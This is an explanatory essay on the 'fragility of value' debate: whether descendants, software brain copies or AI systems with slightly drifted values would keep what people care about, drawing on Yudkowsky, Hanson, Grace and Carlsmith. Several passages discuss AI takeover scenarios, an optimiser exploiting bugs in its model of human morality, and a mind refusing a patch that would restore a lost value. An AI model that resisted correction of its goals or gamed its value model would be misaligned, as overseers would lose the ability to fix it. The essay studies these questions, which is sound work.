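# Fragility of value: how much of what matters would survive in descendants whose values have drifted

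## What it means for descendants' values to drift

Fragility of value is the claim that a small change in the values that shape the future can destroy nearly all of the future's worth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, argued for it in the 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. His examples are artificial minds, but the claim covers any successors whose values differ from those of people alive now, including great-grandchildren and software copies of human brains. Doubters include the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Katja Grace.

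Suppose a firm scans a structural engineer's brain and runs the scan as software. The copy does her job as well as she did, so the firm copies it, and then copies the copies. The original engineer likes new problems for their own sake. She would give up ten hours of leisure a month to avoid designing the same kind of bridge all year. After 5,000 generations of copying, the typical copy would give up only nine hours. The copies' other wants haven't changed. They still love their friends, enjoy music and care whether the bridge stands. How much of what the original engineer cared about is left in the world these copies build?

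The numbers are invented, but they show how drift (gradual change in values from one generation, or one copy of a mind, to the next) can escape notice. A fall from ten hours to nine over 5,000 copyings is about 0.002% per copying. If the same proportional decline continued, the figure would be about three and a half hours after 50,000 copyings and practically zero after 500,000. Drift that wandered up as well as down would take much longer to get that far, if it ever did.

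### The terms of the dispute

The engineer's copy is an emulation, meaning a working software copy of a particular human brain. Its owner can copy it again, edit it and run it at different speeds. On the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson described a computer model of one person's brain that behaves as the person would in the same situation. With artificial eyes, ears, hands and a mouth, it could talk and hold a job. Similarly, an emulator program lets a laptop run games written for an old console, and the games play the same despite the different hardware. Emulations of people are still hypothetical. They matter to this dispute because they would start out with fully human values and could then pass through a great many generations quickly.

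Someone who jogs only to stay healthy values jogging instrumentally, as a way to get something else. If she wants health for its own sake, health is a terminal value for her. One way to tell the two apart is to keep asking why. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) starts from helping people in need. Helping is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good, perhaps, because it pleases them. Sooner or later the answer is that the thing just is good, and the chain stops. (Philosophers use "intrinsic value" for what is good for its own sake. "Terminal value" here is about what somebody wants for its own sake, which is a fact about the person's mind.)

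The same behaviour can come from wanting something for its own sake or as a means to something else. An engineer who tries new designs because they sometimes save steel has an instrumental interest in novelty, and she could drop it without regret once she was sure of the best design. An engineer who valued novelty for its own sake would still want a new problem.

Novelty is one component of value, meaning one of the distinct things that people care about for their own sake. The philosopher William Frankena's long 1973 list of such things includes life, consciousness, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, peace, adventure, and novelty. *Complexity of value*, an entry on LessWrong, the discussion site where much of this debate has taken place, reproduces the list and notes that Frankena's closing "etc." may stand for a great many more.

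Everyday life makes it hard to tell whether these components are separate or whether some reduce to others, because people pursue several at once. Arbital's *Complexity of value* gives the example of an agent that cares about happiness but not separately about freedom. Although freedom often makes people happy, a powerful agent of this kind would not need to protect it, because it would have better ways of producing happiness, such as creating a large number of brains set to maximum happiness.

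Yudkowsky describes a more ordinary case in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. The futurist Greg Stock had argued that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the real thing. Yudkowsky told him that such pills were probably possible and that he would never take one. Stock was surprised, since the pills would be more fun. But Yudkowsky wanted to make discoveries as well as feel the joy of making them, and the pill would give him the enjoyment without the contact with reality.

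Optimisation means searching the available options for the one that scores highest by some standard. A tenant who sorts every listing in the country by rent and takes the cheapest flat optimises much harder than one who takes the cheapest of three, because the search covers more options, though both use the same standard. The harder search can travel further from the flats that either tenant would ordinarily have seen, and that distance becomes important when the searcher has the power to rearrange planets.

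### Three kinds of drift

Values can change in ways that have little in common, and the examples in this literature often switch between them without warning.

Deletion is a change in which one component of a set of values disappears completely. If the copies would no longer give up any leisure for variety, and felt nothing when they started the same bridge for the thousandth time, they would have stopped caring about novelty. Yudkowsky's best-known cases, such as a mind with nearly every human value except boredom, are deletions.

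In a reweighting, every component remains, but some count for more and others for less. The engineer's copies, at nine hours instead of ten, are a mild case. A far stronger one appears in *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications*, which summarizes the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded by Yudkowsky. It describes an alien species that shares almost all of human value but has a much lower setting for boredom, and might spend most of its computing power on minor variations of one peak experience. MIRI uses the aliens to illustrate what happens when a component is *eliminated*, although their boredom is only reduced. This description does not address the substantive question of whether a strong reweighting can have the same effects as a deletion.

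Drift can also add components. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that Frankena's list leaves out wildernesses and animal species, which more and more people think have value in themselves. Adding a component like this is much like reweighting, because all the old components remain but some of their time and resources now go to the new one.

The third possibility, a changed target, is the hardest to see. A component keeps its name but now refers to something slightly different. Imagine that the firm restarts each copy every morning from the same saved state, so that yesterday's bridge seems new again today. Over the generations, the copies come to count a problem as new if it *feels* new to them. Asked whether they value novelty, they would say yes as warmly as the original engineer, and they would give up the same ten hours for it. She would say that none of their problems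 were new. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a subtler version in his essay *An even deeper atheism*, in which people all want to fill the future with the best possible pleasure but have slightly different conceptions of what that pleasure is.

The boundaries between these kinds of drift are not sharp. Enough reweighting amounts to deletion in practice, and so does moving a target far enough from the old one. When the change is small, though, its kind matters a good deal. A questionnaire would immediately reveal the deletion of novelty. It might reveal the reweighting if it included questions about hours, but the changed target would show up only if someone also watched how the copies spent their days.

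### By whose standard

Whether descendants are satisfied by their own values doesn't settle whether their future is worth having. The copies may have lost nothing by their own standard, since they get as much novelty as they want. But a machine that wanted only paperclips (the stock example of an alien goal) would be just as satisfied with a universe made of paperclips. The LessWrong entry adds that such a machine would be asking which action leads to the most paperclips, which is a different question from what is moral, so it would not be disagreeing with people about morality.

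In the fragility debate, "worth" means worth by the standard of present people's values on reflection, which are the values they would endorse after informed and careful thought. For example, a shopper who likes cheap chicken might visit the farm, think about it for a few weeks, and decide that she no longer wants to buy it. The values she ends up with are her values on reflection. MIRI similarly describes idealised values as what people would want if they knew more and understood how they make their own decisions.

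This choice means that some drift does no harm. If the engineer, after enough thought, would have come to see part of her appetite for novelty as mere restlessness, then copies who want a little less of it are no worse by her standard and may be better. Such cases are hard to tell from the rest. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, an interview on cultural drift, Hanson points out that people have greatly changed their values about work, family and death, usually at the end of a fight between factions. The winners then explain why everyone should be pleased with the result, and Hanson asks how far anyone can trust those explanations. People's present approval of a past change does not show that their great-grandparents would have approved of it on reflection.

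A future can meet a human standard without looking human. Yudkowsky says he would welcome a galactic civilisation of strange beings whose pleasures he could not share, and that this welcome is itself one of his values. Any test for telling improvement from decay has to exist somewhere, and he thinks it exists only in human brains. He also cannot count on cleverer descendants to rediscover the test unaided. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds, with some caveats, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

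Present people also disagree about what matters. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, which Yudkowsky regards as a disaster. They might all agree after enough reflection. If not, a future could do well by some people's standards and badly by others'.

A moral realist, who thinks that some things are good regardless of what anyone wants, would use another standard. The philosopher G. E. Moore, for instance, asked which things would be good if they existed by themselves. By a realist standard, drifting from present values could make the future better, because descendants might grasp moral truths that people now miss. Present people's horror at a future would then be only fallible evidence about its worth.

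Whichever standard one picks, it helps to express the result as a share of attainable worth:

share = (worth of the future that happens) ÷ (worth of the best future that could have been reached)

An empty universe counts as zero, and a future full of suffering could score below zero. If the engineer, on reflection, would rate the copies' world at 97 and the best reachable world at 100, the share of value that survives is 0.97. According to the fragility claim, the share would be near zero.

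A future could achieve only a small share of the value that was possible and still be pleasant. If the best reachable future fills a galaxy with excellent lives, one per cent of its worth is still an enormous number of excellent lives. Yudkowsky's essay makes the stronger claim that the future would contain almost nothing of worth, not just that it would lose nearly everything that was possible.

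### Three claims that share a name

People who argue about fragility are often defending or attacking different propositions. At least three are in circulation:

(a) A good future needs some inheritance from human values.

(b) The loss of certain single components of value would be ruinous.

(c) Almost any small change in values would be ruinous.

Yudkowsky holds (a) in a stronger form than the one above. He opens his essay by requiring "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals", where metamorals are the principles by which people revise their morals. Hanson is the critic who most seems to doubt even the weak form. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, his September 2025 response to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he writes that subjective joy and happiness seem likely to be common among minds. If so, a future might contain a fair amount of worth that was not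 inherited.

Claim (b) is also Yudkowsky's, with a qualification that readers tend to omit. He says that there is more than one component whose loss alone would leave the future without value, but that not every loss would do so. MIRI repeats the point about multiple components.

It is less clear who holds (c). Carlsmith says readers can easily take something close to it as the broad lesson of Yudkowsky's work, namely that extreme optimisation for slightly wrong values tends to lead to worthless or horrible places. He does not endorse this lesson as proved, and it is limited to extreme optimisation. Some of Yudkowsky's remarks encourage the reading. Carlsmith quotes him as saying that if one takes an exact specification of worthwhile happiness and begins to mutate it, the value of what a machine would then create "falls off rapidly". MIRI's comparison with a telephone number also encourages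 it, since dialling nine of the ten digits correctly does not connect the caller to someone who is 90% similar. However, Carlsmith reports Grace's observation that the worked examples in the original essay are all rather special ways of being slightly different, which means they illustrate (b).

The LessWrong definition falls between the two. Its reference to losing "even a small part" of the rules that make up human values sounds like (c), but under this definition the loss only *could* lead to results most people would find unacceptable. That is weaker than (b) in one respect, because an unacceptable future need not be worthless. Hanson's title recasts the position as (c) at full strength and extends it from machines to every kind of changed descendant.

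The three claims have different implications for the engineer's copies. The copies inherited nearly everything from her, so (a) gives no reason to think their world is worthless. They still care about novelty, so (b) gives no reason either, unless a reweighting from ten hours to nine has the same effect as a deletion. Only (c) directly implies that almost nothing she valued is left. An argument that a universe of paperclips would be worthless therefore doesn't count against the copies' world, and a proof that their world is good would not refute (a) or (b).

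## The argument that one missing value can empty the future

Yudkowsky begins *Value is Fragile* by saying that its central claim relies on more of his earlier writing than any other he could pick. He puts the amount at 75% of his posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, and thinks that summarising them would take more than a day. He therefore states the conclusion, sketches some of the support and assumes that readers know the rest. A reader who wants to check the argument has to assemble it, and one reasonable way to do so is this:

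1. People value many things for their own sake, and these things do not all reduce to one or two.
2. People have these values because of the particular way their species evolved. A mind could be extremely capable without them.
3. A mind that lacks one of these values will not acquire it later, because it judges any change to its goals by the goals it already has.
4. Valuable things come about because something that values them acts to produce them.
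5. For more than one component of value, a future in which that component is missing is worth almost nothing, however much it has of everything else.
6. Therefore a future shaped by minds that have not inherited human values, in detail and reliably, will contain almost nothing of worth.

The usual support for premise 1 generalises from the case of happiness and freedom. According to LessWrong's entry on complexity of value, for many other pairs on Frankena's list, pursuing the second value is not the best way to get more of the first, yet people would still miss the second if it were gone.

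Premises 2 and 3 answer an objection that Yudkowsky expects, which is that a superintelligence would surely notice that its goals were mistaken and rewrite them. But a mind needs some standard to call its goals mistaken. Suppose that the structural engineer's firm produced a copy with no interest in novelty, and then offered it a patch that would restore the interest. The copy would ask what the patch would do for the things it does want, such as friends, music and sound bridges. If the patch would take time away from those things, the copy would turn it down. (Yudkowsky also expects people to say that boredom must be universal because it is useful. His short answer is that a mind can explore as much as is useful and then stop, whereas people go on wanting new things.)

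Premise 4 is too strong if it means that valuable things can never arise in any other way. Natural selection values nothing, yet it produced friendship, music and creatures who enjoy both. Yudkowsky knows this, and calls evolution's stupidity "morally miraculous". Valuable things could therefore appear again without anyone aiming at them, or as by-products of some other aim. The premise is more plausible if it means that this is unlikely, especially when something powerful would use the same matter and energy for another purpose. Yudkowsky says only that the future would turn out dull "with very high probability".

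### Three minds with something missing

Premise 5 carries most of the weight, and Yudkowsky supports it with three imaginary minds.

A mind with almost all of human value but no boredom would find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time, as far into space as it could reach. Say the mind gives the best possible experience a score of 100 and the next best 99. If a repeat scores as much as the first playing, an hour of the second-best experience always scores a point less, so the mind never chooses it. A person would get bored, so their score for the best experience would fall with each repeat until another experience scored higher.

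How bad this future is depends on how much a repeated experience is worth. Suppose the future has room for a trillion experiences, which could all have been different and about equally good. If repeats are worth nothing, the mind without boredom achieves one trillionth of the possible value. If each repeat is worth 1% of the original, it achieves about 1%. For Carlsmith's friends, who would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, the share is close to 100%. Yudkowsky's description of such a future as "null" therefore holds only if repeats are worth almost exactly nothing.

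Another mind knows which feelings people most enjoy, but doesn't know that those feelings are about things outside the mind. It feels as though it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover and helped a friend, but has done none of these things. Yudkowsky says it has become its own experience machine, after the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary device that can give its user any experience on demand. The case is like Greg Stock's pill, extended to a whole future. Yudkowsky thinks the result would have been good if the mind had pursued both the feelings and the things they are about.

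This example is less clean than the first. Yudkowsky objects that the deceived mind's future is boring and repetitive because its sense of novelty is false, which is largely the same complaint he makes about the mind without boredom. A better test would give the deceived mind a trillion false experiences that really did differ, with a new imaginary discovery and new imaginary evidence every day. Many people would still think something important was missing, but it is less clear that they would say almost nothing of worth was left.

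The last mind has every human value except that it does not care whether anyone experiences anything. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him to some extent. If anything clever enough to make discoveries must also have experiences, the example is impossible. Otherwise, it is probably the most persuasive of the three, since many people who would argue about repeated bliss would agree that a universe in which nobody feels anything is worth very little. Carlsmith, however, knows a few people who are much less enthusiastic than Yudkowsky about a deep tie between consciousness and moral importance, though he calls this a more fringe view.

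All three cases are deletions, and in each the altered mind controls the entire future. They support claim (b), that losing certain single components would be ruinous, some more strongly than others.

### What Yudkowsky concedes

Yudkowsky qualifies his argument by writing "Not every single blow will shatter all value", but he doesn't list the losses that a good future could survive. His argument doesn't rule out that a mind with no sense of humour could build a future that is worse for lacking it but still very good.

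A good future also doesn't have to look familiar. Yudkowsky would welcome a strange galactic civilisation, which he says is what the future looks like "if things go right". He fears a dull future whose loss no one would mourn. He and Nate Soares take a similar position in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book. They count themselves among the technophiles who have learned to distrust hostility to progress and "speciesism" towards AI, and they deny that they are simply siding with humans against machines.

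These concessions leave a gap between premise 5 and the conclusion. If only three or four components are critical, then minds that inherited those would seem safe enough, and it's not obvious why the inheritance would need to be *detailed*. Yudkowsky only sketches an answer. Near the end of *Value is Fragile* he lists what his readers probably want from the future: sentient beings with enjoyable experiences that don't repeat over and over and are tied to something beyond a sequence of pleasant feelings. He says these short English words have hidden details, and refers readers to his other posts.

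The thought is serious, because a mind might inherit the wish not to have the same experience twice and still need to know what counts as the same. If it counted a bridge with one extra rivet as a new bridge, it would have kept the component in name but changed its target. Elsewhere in the essay, Yudkowsky warns of human values being destroyed "or even disturbed in the wrong dimension". These passages come nearest to claim (c), that almost any small change would be ruinous, but they fall short of it because a value that is fragile in some dimensions may be sturdy in the rest.

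### Telephone numbers and mutated happiness

The telephone-number analogy, which both MIRI and LessWrong have used, gets closer to (c). There are 90 ways to get exactly one digit of a ten-digit number wrong, and in each case the caller reaches a stranger or nobody.

Telephone companies hand out numbers without regard to what their customers are like, so two customers with similar numbers may have nothing in common. With street addresses, a visitor who goes to number 41 instead of number 43 is still next door. The telephone analogy shows that a description can be 90% correct and still be useless, but it doesn't show that human values are like telephone numbers rather than addresses, which is what the two sides disagree about.

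Yudkowsky's most direct statement of (c) is a sentence about mutating a specification of happiness. The sentence isn't from *Value is Fragile*, but Carlsmith quotes it next to that essay. Yudkowsky imagines a specification 1,000 bytes long, and worth "falls off rapidly" as it changes.

The sentence gives no rate, and the possible rates lead to very different results. If each altered byte multiplied the worth of the result by 0.9, altering 50 bytes, or 5% of the specification, would leave about 0.5% of the original worth. If each instead subtracted a thousandth of the original worth, the same changes would leave 95%.

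It is also unclear what counts as a small mutation. Suppose a file records the engineer's taste for novelty, ten hours of leisure a month, as the binary number 00001010. Changing the last digit turns ten hours into eleven, changing the fifth digit from the left turns ten into two, and changing the first turns ten into 138. Each edit changes only one digit, but the resulting changes in leisure range from one hour to 128. So random edits to a written definition of happiness could usually wreck it even if people's values can drift a long way, by the sort of steps that values actually take, without much loss. The mutation claim supports (c) for random edits, but it would support (c) for descendants only if their values changed in a similar way.

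### The argument of the 2025 book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025, reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. The 2009 essay removes one value from a nearly human mind, while the book considers what a mind would want if it were made the way companies make AI systems, by training them on data.

They answer that this is very hard to predict. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson paraphrases the core of the argument as the claim that even if we know natural selection or training produced a mind, we can infer little about what it will want outside the setting in which that happened. The standard illustration is contraception. Evolution shaped people entirely for reproductive success, yet people don't mind using condoms, because evolution left them with wants that led to children in the ancestral environment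 but need not do so now.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about machines in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page of the online supplement. A mind that its makers grew rather than designed has a messy set of drives built from shallow rules of thumb. They expect it to steer towards something weird that would look pointless to people. Human extinction would be a side effect, even if the mind resented nobody and had received no wicked instruction.

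The other half of the argument is that very few of the things a mind could want would lead it to produce happy human lives. The book mentions a civilisation in which every home contains a large prime number of stones, in a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion *IABIED misc discussion thread*. Some conceivable mind would choose that, but a mind could choose a great many other things. Yudkowsky and Soares say the same about a future "full of happy, free people", and compare their confidence to predicting that a lottery ticket will lose. They add in *Resources for Chapter 5* that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, so a machine with some other goal would have little reason to keep people around to achieve it.

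A participant in the LessWrong thread asks whether this is just a counting argument, one that infers that an outcome is unlikely because it makes up a small fraction of the possibilities. That inference works for a lottery, where every ticket has the same chance, but training makes some wants more likely than others. It favours wants that lead to the behaviour the trainers reward, much of which is helpfulness to people. The count therefore matters only if the first half of the argument is right and the wants that training favours stop producing the rewarded behaviour once the setting changes.

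Critics have challenged that half as well. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, also on LessWrong, proposes that training a model for a particular task resembles selective breeding more than natural selection. A breeder who wants gentle dogs can watch how each litter behaves, try the dogs in new situations and decline to breed from the ones that bite, whereas natural selection has no purpose and involves no such checks. A breeder can still be fooled by a dog that is gentle only in the kennel, so the analogy suggests that a badly wrong result is less likely but still possible.

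The book's argument supports (a), that a good future needs some inheritance from human values, but doesn't depend on (b) or (c). If a machine's wants are as far from human ones as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, its future could be worthless even if human value were quite robust to small changes. This matters for the dispute about drift because the engineer's copies start with all of her values and lose a little of one, so we can infer hardly anything about the copies from a low opinion of prime-numbered stones.

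### Grace's objection and the best reply

In 2019 Katja Grace published *But exactly how complex and fragile*, a post she describes as being about her own confusions. She does not dispute that human values are complicated, or that any attempt to give them to an AI would get them somewhat wrong, but she doubts that being somewhat wrong means losing everything. The examples she has seen all involve a person trying to write down what is valuable and leaving something out *entirely*, such as boredom or consciousness. These examples provide little evidence about a set of values in which everything is present but some of it is slightly off.

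Grace compares this with describing a face. Someone who wrote a description from scratch might forget to mention nostrils, and a face drawn from it would look horrible. A machine-learning system that had studied many faces would make different errors and usually produce something very facelike. She expects a system that learned about human flourishing from a large number of scenarios to come similarly close. Even the written description could be better than the examples suggest if a hundred people spent a hundred years on it instead of one writer spending an hour. A copy of the engineer with no interest in novelty is like the face without nostrils, whereas a copy that would give up nine hours instead of ten is like a face with slightly narrow nostrils.

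She also points out that the usual argument assumes a sudden takeover in which one AI permanently imposes its values on the world. If AI systems instead became a large part of the world gradually, while people could still modify and replace them, the outcome would depend on whether people corrected the systems' errors faster than the systems gained influence. The world already contains many agents whose aims differ from broad human values, including corporations and a few strange individuals, and it has laws and social pressure to restrain them. Grace already finds that situation fairly alarming, but it isn't obvious to her that imperfect AI would make it worse. Even if slightly wrong values did become permanent, she thinks people might still recognise the result as a wondrous utopia, though not the best possible one.

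Her objection defeats the inference from (b) to (c). It is compatible with (b) itself, since a deletion is the kind of error she agrees could be terrible.

Defenders of fragility can reply that the line between an omission and a slight error isn't always clear. We can say that Yudkowsky's deceived mind omits any concern for contact with reality or, just as accurately, that it has a nearly correct idea of discovery, which includes the excitement and the sense of insight and gets only one thing wrong. This reply works for changed targets, but it doesn't work for the copy at nine hours, whose idea of novelty is the same as the engineer's.

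The best reply accepts that the examples are special and argues that slight errors grow under pressure. Carlsmith says that the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for fragility is extremal Goodhart, in which two standards that are correlated across ordinary options stop being correlated among extreme ones. Grace's learned model produces good faces when someone requests a typical face. But a powerful optimiser would search every possible image for the one the model scored as *most* facelike, and that image might score highest because of the model's mistakes. A commenter on Grace's post makes this objection, predicting that any maximiser would find and exploit "bugs" in its model of human morality. If so, a standard that includes everything that matters could still select a future that lacks something vital.

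Carlsmith says this is not an airtight argument that values have to be exactly right, and that its supporters need to say much more about when and why the correlation breaks down. Some errors are harmless under any amount of search. If the copies scored every possible future at exactly nine-tenths of what the engineer would give it, they would still rank the futures as she does and choose the same one. Lowering only the weight on novelty, however, can change the order. Whether the top-ranked future then changes a little or completely depends on which futures are available and how the other components trade off against novelty. The reply also assumes that somebody is doing the extreme search and that nobody can stop it, so it does not answer Grace's point about correction. At most, it shows that (c) could be true of slightly altered values when they alone steer the future and have great power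 behind them.

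## The argument that changed descendants keep much of what matters

Grace asks how bad the results of slightly wrong values would be. Hanson asks why anyone who accepts the 2025 book's argument about machines should feel better about a future without them. People's values will change anyway, and much of that change will come from some form of selection and training. If that kind of change in an AI's values makes the future worthless, the same kind of change in our great-grandchildren's values ought to as well.

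*If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* concludes that the book's arguments "prove way too much". This kind of objection applies an argument to a new subject to test whether the conclusion is believable. The book argues that training reveals little about what a mind will later want, and that few of the things a mind could want are good. Both claims can be applied to people.

Schools, markets and competition between cultures will have shaped the people of the year 3000, so the same reasoning implies that their world will be nearly worthless too. (Hanson adds that the argument would also have them killing anyone weaker, but that is a separate matter from what their world would be worth.)

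The objection fails if either half is more true of machines than of people, because the substitution is then unfair. It also fails if the conclusion about people is correct, even if it is unwelcome.

### An old worry about descendants

Hanson has made this point for more than a decade. A LessWrong post, *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, reproduces his response to a chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon on the risks of machine intelligence. He says their concerns "depend little on how artificial will be our descendants". To show this, he replaces the machines with "descendants" in a passage warning that an AI may destroy what people value unless someone programs it to preserve those things, and the passage still makes sense.

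He bases the comparison on three historical trends: humanity's power has grown, that growth has sped up, and values have changed faster when power grew faster. Lifespans have not shortened to compensate, so people now see values change more in their lifetimes than their ancestors did, and they share the world with younger, more powerful people whose values they dislike.

In a later post, *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson predicts that technological and economic change will speed up more than fiftyfold in the next century or so, and that culture will roughly keep pace. At fifty times today's rate, a thousand years of cultural change would take twenty years. He reports that most people who responded still worried far more about AI than about human descendants. They presumed that the humans would share more of their values, but couldn't explain much about why.

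Some people have told Hanson that the difference is speed, since AI might change faster than any human culture. He answers that he doesn't see why clock time should matter, rather than the number of events the changing creatures live through. Suppose the structural engineer's copies run a thousand times faster than she did. In one calendar year they live through a thousand years of projects and friendships, so a change that looks sudden by the calendar is slow to them. However fast they change, the worth of their world depends on where their values end up. Speed matters mainly if somebody on the slower clock is supposed to notice and correct mistakes.

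A more serious reply in the LessWrong post is that we could also call a nuclear weapon or a computer virus our "descendant". Someone who treats AI systems as descendants needs to show that they resemble descendants in the ways that matter. This is a fair demand, because the differences remain even when an argument omits them. A commenter on the post points out that emulations, unlike AI systems, don't have the problem of getting human values into the mind in the first place. The same difference set the engineer's copies apart from the book's machines.

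### Accepting the conclusion

Another response is to agree that human drift would be a disaster too. In 2010 Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to LessWrong, criticised what he called "value deathism". He used "deathists" to mean people who believe death is almost impossible to avoid and talk themselves into thinking it is desirable or isn't real. Nesov thought Hanson and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel were doing something similar with values. Goertzel doubted that human value was particularly fragile, and Hanson thought it acceptable, if not ideal, for descendants' values to differ from ours as ours differ from our ancestors'. Nesov replied that how hard a loss is to prevent has no bearing on how bad it is, and that gradual change only makes the same loss easier to overlook.

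Nesov is right about the logic. If the engineer learned that her copies would certainly lose all interest in novelty, the certainty wouldn't make their world any better. But his point leaves open how much she would lose. He says that a future shaped by other values won't be anywhere near as good as it could have been, which would be true whether the share of attainable worth were 0.4 or 0.001. To defend the fragility claim for all descendants, he would also have to assume that ordinary human drift goes far enough, in directions that matter enough, to bring the share close to zero.

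History provides a rough check on that assumption, since our own values have drifted from our ancestors'. Carlsmith thinks we should ask whether the ancient Greeks, on reflection, would approve of us, rather than whether we are glad that they didn't make our values more Greek. He points out that nearly everyone is glad of the process that gave them their own values. Even beings who wanted as much suffering as possible would be glad that nobody had interfered with theirs. On one traditional story, the Greeks would approve of us, because someone could explain to Aristotle why slavery is wrong and he would come to agree.

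Hanson discussed this question with the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in a series of recorded conversations. *Tales from the Drift Wars*, by the game designer Frank Lantz, is mostly a condensed paraphrase of the series, so the wording is often Lantz's. In his account, Mowshowitz thinks that an average ancient Greek or Egyptian would get over the shock of the modern world, find a lot of good in it, and on reflection endorse most of its values. Hanson lists things they would object to, including the neglect of their gods and family lineages, disrespect for elders, promiscuity and self-indulgence. Mowshowitz answers that much of this was instrumental. He says people worshipped Apollo for practical reasons, and a Greek who learned that the worship no longer served any purpose would be fine with giving it up. Hanson replies that many attitudes to marriage, children, war and death are not instrumental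 in the minds of the people who hold them.

Hanson's argument relies on two claims that are in some tension. The comparison between people and machines is fair only if human values are very changeable, but the conclusion about human descendants is absurd only if past changes preserved much of what earlier people cared about. The more changeable he says human values are, the harder it is to maintain that much was preserved. If the Greeks would be horrified by us even after full reflection, then by their standard drift did destroy most of what mattered, and the conclusion about human descendants is not absurd. Carlsmith similarly asks why future values would be good if they would horrify us even on reflection. Hanson's best reply is that customs changed enormously while something more general survived.

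### A shared brain

Grace and Mowshowitz both suggest that people are less changeable than Hanson thinks. In Lantz's account, Grace says that an AI could have any values but that humans couldn't, possibly because they are a particular kind of biological creature. Mowshowitz says he would be mostly fine with a galaxy-wide civilisation that had the values of China in 2000 BC, and he attributes this to features of physical, biological humans. If they are right, the first half of the argument is false for people, because we know what sort of brain people in the year 3000 will have and so can say quite a lot about what they will want.

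This reply assumes that the brain fixes the values that matter, not just appetites such as hunger. Grace proposes that instrumental values change a lot while a core, such as experiencing happiness, stays much the same. Hanson answers that ancient people cared little about happiness compared with us, and that anthropology shows how varied human values can be. Even if he is wrong, the limits the brain sets might be too wide to help. People with the same kind of brain have run both monasteries and slave markets, so the reply works only if everything descendants are likely to settle on within the human range is reasonably good.

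The reply also assumes that descendants keep human brains. The engineer's copies start with hers, but her firm can edit the copies, and genetic engineering could similarly change the brains of biological people. So the reply is strongest for unmodified humans over a few thousand years and weakens as drift becomes more dramatic.

The case for fragility also depends on AI systems being different from people. Hanson and the quantum computing researcher Scott Aaronson discussed whether Plato would find the present ordinary after living in it for ten years. Hanson noted that many people expect minds like ours to converge with enough shared experience, while other minds would just wander. But he thinks AI systems will start out on the same path as people. Aaronson agreed that they learn from humanity's collective output, but added that Yudkowsky's side regards any resulting resemblance as temporary.

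A commenter on Hanson's 2025 essay instead distinguishes deliberate change from random change. A knowledgeable engineer can improve an engine's design, even though most ways of banging iron together don't produce an efficient engine. But someone who altered the blueprint at random would soon have an engine that didn't run. On this view, descendants are safe if people who enjoy life deliberately make more people who enjoy life.

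That is a good answer for deliberate changes, but Hanson doesn't believe that most changes in values are deliberate. According to Lantz's paraphrase, he thinks that argument does little to change values and that people mostly go along with their world. If so, the commenter's reply counts against ordinary cultural change too, which returns us to Nesov's position. But selection among cultures is closer to a third case than to either of the commenter's. In this case, a factory alters blueprints at random, tests every engine and keeps the designs that sell best. Its engines would go on running, although they might lose features that the original engineer loved and buyers didn't pay for.

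### Hanson's three doubts

A successful "proves too much" objection shows only that something in the argument is wrong, not that descendants will keep much of what matters. Hanson goes further and names three claims he thinks we can reasonably doubt.

The first doubt is about Hanson's suggestion that joy is common among minds, for which his essay gives no argument. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a machine could feel joy and marvel at the universe, but they think its makers would have to build in the ability carefully. Hanson came closer to an argument when he talked to Grace. He said that if customers care whether an AI has experiences, they will want to buy ones that at least seem to have them, and the easiest way to seem to have experiences might be to have them. Grace wasn't sure that conscious joy could be added so easily, and suspected that people might prefer assistants and chauffeurs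 without experiences. Hanson also said that nobody will ever see physical proof of consciousness, which makes his own estimate as hard to check as anyone else's.

If he is right about joy, the future is much less likely to be worth exactly nothing, but how much better it is depends on what else one values. Carlsmith's bliss-loving friends might be delighted by a galaxy of joyful minds, whatever those minds were doing. Yudkowsky would still care whether the joy was repetitive and whether it was about anything real.

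The second doubt is about the claim that past selection or training predicts nothing about later wants. Falk Lieder, commenting on a January 2026 repost of *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, argues that the standard examples of surprising wants were predictable. An animal with a limited brain needs quick ways to detect when it has done something useful, such as finding energy-rich food. Its detectors can check only a few features, and only as precisely as the environment it evolved in required. Sucralose has the feature that the sugar detector checks for, so we should expect people to like it.

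Erich Grunewald replies that Lieder's method works for sweeteners and contraception but not for peacocks' tails. No one would have deduced poetry, chess, comedy, monasticism or philosophy from natural selection either. The method might let us predict that detectors will misfire, but not how.

Together, they make the strong claim look false, but not the weaker claim that we could predict some things about our descendants and still not know what their world will be worth. For example, we might predict that they will like sweet things but not whether they will care about discovery. Most people are glad that evolution's unpredictable products include poetry and chess, but their approval is weak evidence that the next unpredictable products will be good, because the same process made the minds they judge with.

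In the conversation with Grace, Hanson also described which values he expects to last. Many exist because they serve some purpose in their environment, so they should persist as long as the purpose does. Others are "spandrels", by-products of adaptation that serve no purpose of their own, and he asked whether those are the ones people fear losing. He told Mowshowitz that some features survive because they are hard to change once everyone has built around them. Cities stay where they are and human languages persist, even though other arrangements would have worked. Descendants could inherit a good deal in this way. But what persists because it is hard to change need not be what matters most, since descendants could keep our cities and languages without enjoying anything.

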